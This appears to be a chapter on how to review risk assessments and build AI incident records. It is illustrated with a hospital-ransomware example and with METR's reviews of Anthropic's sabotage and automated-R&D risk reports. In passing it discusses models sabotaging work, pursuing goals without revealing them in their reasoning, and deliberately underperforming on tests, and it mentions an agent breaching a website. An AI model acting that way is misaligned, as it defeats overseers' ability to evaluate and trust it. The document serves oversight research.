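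The reviewer then asks for access to whatever the conclusions depend on. For the hospital, this includes each expert's separate answers, the model's test logs and the code that combines the estimates. Some important facts may not be in any document. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on, and followed up in writing and in calls. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. A hospital reviewer might ask whether anyone had run a test and left out the result.

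Next, the reviewer goes through the claims one at a time. For each major claim, METR separately judges whether the company has presented the evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. These verdicts can differ. For example, if the assessors base their 32% break-in rate on a poll of the developer's staff, a reviewer might reject the poll but accept the 32% because someone else has since published a trial that supports it.

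To search for missing scenarios, the reviewer should write a list before reading the assessors' list, because reading theirs first would make it harder to think of others. The reviewer might list a gang that encrypts nothing but steals patient records and threatens to publish them. The assessors' scenario ends with encryption, so checking their 50% success rate for that step would not uncover the omission. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, repeat McDermid's earlier observation that risk assessments seldom anticipate the events that cause losses in large computer systems.

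Finally, the reviewer records each disagreement, how serious it is and how the assessors responded. METR calls an issue critical if it is likely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim without changing that conclusion, and a minor one is very unlikely to matter. The record should include the verdict on the original draft, because a review of only the corrected version would not show how many corrections the draft needed. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 report, one of the version it received and one that allowed for expected corrections, and recommended that people read the first.

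### A list of faults to look for

Rae and colleagues compiled a long list of faults from standards, academic papers, published reviews and their own experience. They sorted the faults into levels by how badly each one undermines an assessment. To reach a level, an assessment must have none of the faults from the levels below.

| Level | Effect of the faults | Faults on the list | Hospital example |
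|---|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct what the assessors did | Missing sources; unstated purpose or methods | No source for the $4 million per attack |
| Two: invalid | The faults add far more uncertainty than the assessors were trying to measure | Missing causes; wrong assumptions about safeguards; conclusions that don't match the details | An assumption that hospital backups always work |
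| Three: valid but inaccurate | The faults add about as much uncertainty as the assessors were trying to measure | False independence; careless use of expert opinion | Multiplying average success rates when some gangs are far more skilled than others |

At Level Four, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from limits in the data and in scientific knowledge. Even a faultless hospital assessment couldn't predict exactly how many gangs will attack next year.

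The levels suggest an order of work. Debating whether an attack costs $4 million is pointless until reviewers know where the figure came from. Rae and colleagues think a competent engineer can safely use a flawed assessment for some purposes if it is fully documented, because the engineer can allow for the flaws, but nobody can safely use one without adequate documentation.

Some faults can look like good results. A result that exactly meets a target is one of the Level Two faults, so if the developer's limit is $100 million and the assessors' total is $99.9 million, the reviewer should ask what the total was in earlier drafts. Failing to report uncertainty is another Level Two fault. Reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an early calculation of accident risks at American nuclear plants, complained that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

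Parts of the list apply well to AI, although it was not written with AI in mind. One Level Two fault is an invalid assumption about how easily people can detect a problem. An assessor who takes for granted that someone would notice if a model deliberately underperformed in tests may be making that mistake. Rae and colleagues also expect many of the faults to be common in assessments that use words instead of numbers, as Anthropic's ratings do.

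Rae and colleagues compared their list with reviews of real assessments, but they assigned the levels by judgement and call the scheme a hypothesis. They had not tested whether assessments at higher levels predict accidents better. A reviewer can therefore use the list to find reasons to distrust an estimate, but not to certify that the estimate is right.

### Testing the reviewer

Assessors can plant mistakes to test how observant a reviewer is. Murray and colleagues mixed three false estimates with nine genuine ones, and SaferAI's reviewer caught all three.

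Catching all three false estimates is encouraging, but three is too few to show that the reviewer would catch most such errors. If a reviewer notices each false estimate with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all three is p³, which is 5% when p is 0.37. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. To show a rate of at least 80% at the same confidence, a reviewer would have to catch 14 planted false estimates out of 14, and to show 90%, 29 out of 29.

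The result also depends on how many of the nine genuine estimates the reviewer challenged. A reviewer who challenged all 12 estimates would catch all three false ones without any skill. One who picked six at random would have a one in 11 chance of catching all three, and one who picked three at random would have a one in 220 chance.

Planted mistakes can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the hospital assessors plant 15 mistakes, and the reviewer finds 12 of them (80%) along with eight real ones. If the real mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones, those eight are also about 80% of the total, so there were about ten real mistakes and about two remain.

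Real mistakes are probably harder to find than planted ones, such as a figure changed from $4 million to $40 million. The assessors may have missed a whole scenario, and they can't test the reviewer with one they haven't thought of. They can approximate that test by deleting a scenario they know about, such as the attack through a shared software supplier, from the reviewer's copy. If the reviewer never asks about suppliers, the assessors should be less confident that the reviewer would notice other missing scenarios.

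### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and rates it very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and an external one by METR. METR agreed with the conclusion and listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic had since addressed.

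METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden intentions. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any plan for sabotage would probably show up in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing anything about it. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence. Anthropic also treated the ease of tricking the model with malicious instructions as evidence of its limited ability, but METR saw little connection between the two.

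METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with access to the unredacted text, and thought it mostly presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR published a much more critical review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's models were by then scoring near the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

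The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as those who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, so the follow-up was far more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. The heading above the key question may also have influenced people, since it referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

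The survey would probably count as careless use of expert opinion, a Level Three fault on Rae and colleagues' list. Reporting a missing answer as a "no" looks more like a Level Two fault, a conclusion that doesn't match the details.

METR also found a gap in the argument, which no survey of this kind could fill. Even if Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's whole job, it might do enough of it to speed up AI development dramatically. For example, humans could still choose the research direction while AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

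METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It based its conclusion on its own tests, and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the February report was a sound basis for decisions at the time.

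Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The report also covered automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

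*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A reviewer with only the public text could hardly have raised this objection, because the public statement was consistent with a factor of 1.97.

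Individual reviewers' views can be firmer than their organisation's formal verdict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Access, redaction and independence

The terms of METR's work changed during this period. For the May review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It had the same powers over a review of the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing from either review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none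 of their conclusions before publication.

A veto can mislead readers even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose outsiders review ten assessments and four of the reviews are unfavourable. If the developers block two of the unfavourable reviews, the public sees eight reviews, of which a quarter are unfavourable instead of two fifths. The May arrangement had a partial safeguard, because METR could say throughout that a review was under way, and people might have noticed if none appeared.

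In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

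Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, however, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redaction mattered a great deal in METR's next project, an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's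 reason was that the information could help other developers speed up too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The October review had none, but its reviewers had seen only one document, whereas the November assessment had many because METR had seen far more. Readers learn more from knowing what kind of information was redacted and whether the conclusions depend on it. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted information about differences between models, and the company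 added a description of what it had shared. Where even a summary would reveal too much, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's reasoning.

An evaluator that owns no shares in AI companies can still depend on them. Donations fund METR, but AI companies supply the access and computing credits it needs for its work. An evaluator that offends a company may worry that it won't be invited back. The company also controls what the evaluator sees. During the autumn investigation, Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

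An evaluator would be in a stronger position if someone other than the company's managers had commissioned the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can commission such a review. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested an external review of the August report.

### Several teams, one chemical plant

Even a reviewer with full access is judging someone else's account of the problem. Researchers in Europe have twice tested what happens when several teams independently assess the same chemical plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the first exercise in the late 1980s, in which 11 teams assessed an ammonia plant. About ten years later, seven teams assessed an ammonia storage site in a project called ASSURANCE.

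According to Rae and colleagues' summary of these benchmark exercises, the teams had the same source data but chose their own methods. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by as much as a million.

The gap between two estimates of the same risk sets a minimum on the larger of their errors. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 32 or more (the square root of 1,000), whatever the true value is. If they differ by a factor of a million, at least one is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

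Whether an error matters depends on how close the estimate is to the limit. Rae and colleagues describe an aircraft system allowed to develop a dangerous fault no more than once in a million flight hours. If engineers estimate 0.8 faults per million hours, an error of more than 0.2 could lead them to approve an unsafe system. If a regulator's limit for hospital ransomware were $150 million a year, the $96 million estimate would be accurate enough only if the true figure were less than 1.6 times as large. If teams' estimates differed as much as those in the chemical exercises, the choice of team could easily decide whether the model passed.

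Rae and colleagues conclude that quantitative risk assessments are not accurate enough to support decisions that depend on the total. The exercises may overstate the problem for an industry that prescribes a single method, but the Dutch experience suggests that a common method mainly makes the answers more alike. Rae and colleagues still believe that a well-conducted assessment probably helps people design safer systems, though nobody has properly tested whether it does so better than cheaper, non-numerical methods. They suggest that several assessments by people with different backgrounds could be worth paying for even if the totals never agree, because each team may notice a hazard that the others overlooked.

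To learn from a repeat assessment, the hospital assessors need to compare its parts, as well as its total, with those of the original. If the second team expects 900 attempts a year, a 4% success rate and damage of $10 million per successful attack, its total is $360 million a year, or 3.75 times the original estimate.

When the teams meet, they find that the second one counted some automated probes of hospital networks as attempts. Without these, it expects 450 attempts and the same 8% success rate as the first team. It also included the cost of cancelled operations, and excluding that cost reduces its damage figure to $4 million. Different definitions of damage explain a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.5 is a real disagreement about how many attacks will occur, which the teams can investigate. They also have to decide whether cancelled operations belong in the total, a question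 that a reviewer might never have raised.

A full repeat is expensive, so the assessors may prefer to have a second team redo only the list of scenarios and the estimate of the most uncertain factor. The second team should get the same model description and question as the first, but not the first team's figures. Otherwise it may anchor on them, as SaferAI's experts might have anchored on the base rates they received.

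Full repeat assessments seem to be rare for AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes fairly close. METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of reviewing the companies' assessments. It wasn't a blind repeat, at least for Anthropic, because METR had reviewed Anthropic's own account of a related risk a few months before.

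### Predicted errors and real crews

Comparing teams can't show which is right. Nuclear researchers have also compared teams' predictions with what people did. A reactor's risk assessment has to include the chance that its operators will make a mistake in an emergency, and analysts have developed many methods for estimating it.

In the International HRA Empirical Study, 13 teams used human reliability analysis (HRA) to predict how operators would cope with emergencies such as a burst tube in a steam generator. Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced those emergencies in a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and the teams made their predictions without seeing how the crews had done. The predictions differed considerably, and no method reliably identified which tasks the crews would find hardest and why. In a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, even teams using the same method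 could reach quite different answers, so some of the variation came from the analysts' own judgement.

Fourteen crews are too few to test a small probability. If all 14 complete a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. That result would be consistent with a prediction that one crew in a thousand will fail and also with a prediction of one in ten. The researchers therefore included more difficult versions of the emergencies, and compared predictions with results on the order of difficulty and the reasons for crews' problems as well as the probabilities.

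The hospital assessors could copy this design with a practice network. Before volunteers try to attack it with the model's help, one team might predict that most will fail to break in, and another that most will get in but set off an alarm as they move through the network. Fifty volunteers would probably be enough to distinguish these predictions, but far too few to distinguish a 5% success rate for complete attacks from an 8% rate.

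### When the teams agree

Suppose instead that the second hospital team's total is $105 million, close to the first team's $96 million. Both totals could still be wrong, because the teams may have used the same police records of past attacks. If hospitals report only a third of attacks to the police and the teams' other estimates are correct, the true figure is around $300 million, about three times either team's total.

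The difference between the two totals can't reveal such an error. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, each team's estimate can be written as

xᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

where t is the true value, s is the error that all the teams share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to team i. Subtracting one estimate from another leaves e₁ − e₂, because both t and s cancel out. Adding more teams of the same kind gives a better idea of how large the separate errors are, but no information about s. This is why Rae and colleagues treat agreement between teams as necessary for accuracy but not sufficient.

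Two estimates of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic were only partly independent. Anthropic privately estimated a speedup of just under two times for the summer, and METR later concluded that by October progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR chose its own methods, but it had read Anthropic's private report, and both estimates relied on the company's internal data.

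METR's estimate also depended on how it analysed the data. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Two teams that happened to make the same choices could have agreed on 1.9 without learning that 1.4 was also defensible.

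The best second team is therefore one likely to make different mistakes. If the first hospital team used police records, the second could use insurance claims or hospitals' own logs. If the first consisted of computer security specialists, the second could include people who have investigated or negotiated with gangs.

Before comparing totals, each team can also list the assumptions that would change its answer most if they were wrong. An assumption on both lists needs checking against outside evidence, because a third team that makes the same assumption can't test it. For example, both hospital teams might list the assumption that the police records are complete. The assessors would then need to find out how many attacks were not reported to the police.

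## Building an incident record fit for testing

The hospital assessors want to know how many attacks happened last year, including ones the police never heard about. They need an *incident record*, a collection of reported harms or near harms, coded for counting. They also need to know its *capture rate*, the share of all real incidents that reach the record. If the record lists eight successful attacks, the assessors' prediction of 24 may have been three times too high, or it may have been right and the record captured only a third of the attacks.

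### Four public sources

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) so that engineers and product managers could look up what had gone wrong with systems like theirs. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

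The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risks. It works much like the AIID but also accepts controversies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 905 entries for the repository in May 2024, when the AIID had 657.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents. It collects none itself, so it can't confirm the AIID's counts.

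| Source | What counts as an incident | Size | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | About 1,600 (July 2026) | Editors tag the developer, the deployer, those harmed and the system |
| AIAAIC | An event, usually sudden, that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 905 (May 2024) | Year, country, sector, operator, developer, system and technology |
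| OECD monitor | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm; a "hazard" is one that plausibly could | About 18,900, including hazards (November 2026) | Language models add the type of harm, severity, country and those affected |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AIID | 1,600 | Language models add the cause, the type of risk and a severity from 1 to 5 for each of several kinds of harm |

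The OECD's total is nearly 12 times the AIID's, partly because the OECD counts a wider range of events. In November 2026 its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Norway's limits on new data centres as a hazard and an airline's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident. The monitor's growth is also hard to determine, because its methodology page gives the daily intake as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

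The assessors can't test the hospital estimate directly against any of the four sources. The $96 million covers all ransomware attacks on hospitals, with or without AI, but these sources leave out attacks that didn't involve AI. The AIID also excludes many blocked attempts, so the assessors couldn't use it to check the figure of 300 attempts either. They have to build their own record, but they can borrow the databases' methods.

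### Making a usable record

Before collecting data, the assessors write down what they will count, which has to match the claim they want to test. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For hospitals, the question might be "Among hospitals that a gang tries to break into, how many have their patient records encrypted in a calendar year?" This leaves out cases where a gang steals records without encrypting them, so assessors who want to count those cases have to change the question before they see the data.

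An incident record also needs a rule for which near harms to include. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker who cut the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detected its own fault and shut down, the event usually doesn't count. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of failures, but the resulting record contains few cases of built-in safeguards working, so it can't show how often they work.

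The next step is to merge reports of the same event. The early AIID grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes under one incident number. Reports of a later lawsuit or investigation also belong with the original incident. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events, and a long-running story could count several times. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that matches new reports to existing incidents, which would help editors as the number of reports grows.

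The opposite problem is one entry that stands for many harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The model found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 were composites that could cover many people, and three others described safety tests. The model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, compared with two the year before. Entries therefore rose sixfold and estimated conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a believable measure of how much more harm chatbots did. The hospital assessors should record how many hospitals each event affected, so that an attack on a supplier that hits 30 hospitals is recorded as one event affecting 30 hospitals.

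Two people then code the cause and severity of each event without seeing each other's answers. They should report how well they agreed before discussing their differences, and simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two coders each call 10 of 100 attacks severe, but only three attacks are on both lists. They agree on 86% of cases, because most attacks are plainly not severe. Two coders who picked their 10 at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

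κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Real coders have not done much better on severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. With agreement this weak, a rise in the number of "severe" incidents may only reflect a change of coder.

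The MIT team also compared eight language models' classifications with the verdicts the experts reached after discussion. With revised instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those verdicts at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other on all five classifications. But the team had developed the revisions on the same ten incidents, and a joint verdict is probably easier to match than one expert's first opinion. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

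The coders also judge whether AI contributed, using Atherton and McGregor's test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For a ransomware attack, the answer will often be "unknown", because hospitals can rarely see what software a gang used to plan its break-in. The assessors should therefore record every attack and put AI's role in a separate column, with "unknown" as an option. If they kept only the confirmed AI cases, the total would be far too low to compare with the predicted 24.

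Finally, each event needs at least two dates: when it happened and when somebody first reported it. The AIID incidents added between May and July 2026 include an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which a count by date of entry would treat as new. Counting by date of occurrence gives totals for the latest months that are too low until the reports arrive. If half of a year's hospital attacks become public before the year ends, assessors who predicted 24 should expect to find 12 on record on New Year's Eve. The assessors should also save a dated copy of the record, since editors may later merge or reclassify entries.

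### What gets reported

Even a careful record can be a poor sample of AI incidents, because the big databases rely mainly on newspapers, which favour sudden and dramatic events. Newspapers are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a slightly unfair ranking of job applicants, who may not even know that software ranked them. One recent AIID entry concerns hiring tools that allegedly scored applicants in secret. Companies also have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own products, and a hospital that pays a ransom may prefer to keep quiet.

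Most reports are in English, but one editor's search can change the count for a whole country. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local coverage and worked backwards through older cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs there, but Kosovo's low count before the search was just as misleading.

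More reporting can also look like more harm. The AIID added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), so the 148 added in the summer of 2026 were an increase of 47%, but part of that rise came from working through a backlog of older material. The OECD notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the number of articles about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

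In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) show how such a record can be useful and how it can mislead. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault. They excluded the OECD's monitor because software curates it and it uses a broader definition. Two of the researchers trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion, but the paper's description of its method doesn't include how often they disagreed.

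Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%), and false statements by the AI system ("hallucination") contributed to 56 (11%). Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found that the person using the system was usually the one harmed. The contrast may reflect a real difference between generative and older AI, but some of it may be due to the earlier analysis using language models to code the incidents.

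The study is good evidence that these kinds of harm occur and of how they come about, but its percentages are much weaker evidence of how common each kind is, as Li and colleagues say. For example, the databases might capture 5% of malicious uses but only 1% of harmful hallucinations, because people who act on a chatbot's bad advice rarely tell a journalist. The 198 malicious cases would then represent about 4,000 real ones and the 56 hallucinations 5,600, so harmful hallucinations would be more common.

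The researchers also assumed the worst when a report did not say whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This assumption is reasonable for mapping possible harms, but anyone using the data to check a severity estimate would need to separate the assumed harms from the confirmed ones.

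### Turning a count into a rate

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × capture rate

If use of an AI system doubles, the capture rate rises by half, and each use becomes a third less likely to cause harm, recorded incidents double (2 × 1.5 × 0.67) even though the system has become safer. To find the harm per use, an analyst needs a *denominator*, a measure of how much people used the system or how often they were exposed to it.

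Aviation has had good denominators, such as passenger miles, for decades. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which can't be calculated from crash reports alone. Among AI systems, driverless taxis come closest, because Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven. For most other AI harms, Mengesha and colleagues find that data on use either don't exist or aren't public. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of people, but such totals are little help in estimating the risk of hospital ransomware, because very few of those people belong to criminal gangs.

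Analysts can sometimes estimate exposure from other data. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to fraud with cloned voices by combining census figures with surveys of how many people encounter such scams. If no data support even a rough figure, they would ask experts for a plausible range and abandon the estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100, which is better than dividing by an invented number.

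The right denominator depends on the claim being tested. The assessors predict that successful attacks on hospitals will rise from 10 to 24 a year, while attempts rise from 200 to 300. An attempt would then be 1.6 times as likely to succeed, which measures how much the model helps a gang. The risk per hospital would be 2.4 times as large, which matters more to a hospital deciding what to spend on defence. Counting attempts requires the hospitals' network logs, because a developer's count of accounts banned for hacking would include only the users it caught.

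Trends are easier to estimate than levels. If the record captures a third of attacks in both years, the recorded number rises by the same factor as the true number, 2.4. Mengesha and colleagues therefore compare growth in harm with growth in exposure, and sort the results into categories such as "escalating", where both exposure and harm per exposure are rising. But the capture rate only cancels out if it stays the same. If each year's true number could be twice or half the estimate, at 95% confidence, and the two errors are independent, the observed 2.4-fold rise would be consistent with anything from a 10% fall to a 6.4-fold increase.

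### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed.

Suppose one database has 200 incidents and another has 150, with 60 in common. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150, or 40%. If inclusion in one database makes inclusion in the other no more or less likely, the first should also contain about 40% of all incidents. Its 200 entries then imply a total of 200/0.4, or 500. In general,

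N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two databases and m is the number of incidents in both. Together the databases hold 200 + 150 − 60, or 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing and the combined capture rate is 58%. Chance alone would put the total anywhere from about 420 to 580.

The result depends heavily on matching the entries correctly. If different titles or dates hid 15 of the 60 matches, the analyst would find only 45 and estimate a total of 667. A more serious problem is that the databases may not be independent. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media. Incidents that no journalist covered will usually be missing from both, however many there are.

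Suppose newspapers covered 500 incidents, and two databases independently picked up 40% and 30% of them. The databases would have 200 and 150 entries, with 60 in common, as before. The calculation would correctly estimate the 500 incidents in the newspapers, but the true total could be 5,000. If both databases were also more likely to include famous cases, they might have 100 entries in common instead of 60, and the estimate would fall to 300, which is too low even for the incidents in the newspapers. An estimate from two such databases is best treated as a minimum.

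Comparing sources that learn of incidents in different ways gives a better estimate of the total. Suppose the police know of eight successful attacks on hospitals and insurers know of nine, with three on both lists. The estimated total is 24 (8 × 9 ÷ 3), which matches the assessors' prediction and implies that the police missed 16. With so few matches, one more would lower the estimate to 18, and one fewer would raise it to 36. The estimate may also be too low because the lists are linked. If insurers pay only when a hospital has gone to the police, for example, the overlap will be too large.

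### Which incidents companies must report

Laws could make records more complete by requiring companies to report incidents that journalists haven't uncovered. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026 and found them narrow and scattered.

| Law | Who must report what | When it applies | Must anyone publish the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 | No |
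| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Developers and the organisations using the systems report serious incidents to national authorities | Not yet, because of a postponement | No |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | From 2027 | No |

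An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This should also delay incident reports for those systems. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models, also calls on developers to collect and analyse data after release. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data, so two developers could follow both and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

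An ordinary $4 million attack on a hospital would probably be too small to qualify under the California and New York laws, although a national shutdown might. Mengesha and colleagues object that the European definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Reports also go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them. An official with access might be able to use them to test a risk assessment, but outside researchers could not.

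More reporting rules may follow. The OECD's monitor reports that Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department's website in June. The regulator is to require rapid incident reports. Anyone tracking incidents over time should record when each reporting duty begins, because the count is likely to jump even if harm stays the same.

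### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation supplements compulsory reports with voluntary ones. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine people or suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before making reports public. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway therefore has a reason to report an event that might otherwise have stayed secret.

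Voluntary incident reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is, even in aviation. Aviation can combine them with compulsory accident investigations and counts of flights and miles.

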